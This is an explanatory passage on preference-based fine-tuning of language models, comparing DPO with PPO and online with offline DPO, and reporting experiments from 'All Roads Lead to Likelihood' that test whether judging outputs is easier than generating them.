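In the safety experiments, data can greatly affect DPO's results. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, with no change to the DPO algorithm. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, similar to PPO, but the responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

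### Testing the generation–verification hypothesis

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* removes most of these differences by using the DPO loss for everything. Its experiments trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. For online DPO, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 responses from the policy to each prompt, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The hyperparameters were the same throughout. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with human-written ones:

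| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training cannot explain its higher win rate. The second pass improved the smaller model, which suggests that one pass was not enough to train it fully.

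The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer comparisons to learn a good reward model than to learn a good policy directly. The second stage of training then searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rewards. This would explain why methods differ even when their networks have the same size and design, because training favours simple functions over complicated ones that the network could also represent.

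Several results fit this hypothesis. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as larger reward models. On held-out comparisons, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO raised the win rate by only about half a percentage point, so the benefit does not seem to come simply from more samples.

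If the hypothesis is right, online training should also stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. The paper first tested this with two-word summaries, which are simple to write, and online DPO improved the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second test, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a hidden human-written one, so judging accurately would require knowing the hidden text. Online DPO scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.358 for a second offline pass.

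The overlap test is less decisive than it looks because a reward model that cannot predict the hidden text gives online training little useful feedback, so most explanations of the online advantage would imply no improvement. The two-word test avoids that problem but changes the length and variety of responses as well as the difficulty of writing them. The paper says the other explanations are hard to rule out completely.

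These experiments compare online with offline DPO, so they do not estimate PPO's error. But the hypothesis depends on a good solver, since the corresponding theorem assumes that the second stage finds the exact optimum for the simple reward model. A solver with a large optimality gap could return a policy outside the narrower set and lose the statistical advantage gained from the reward model.
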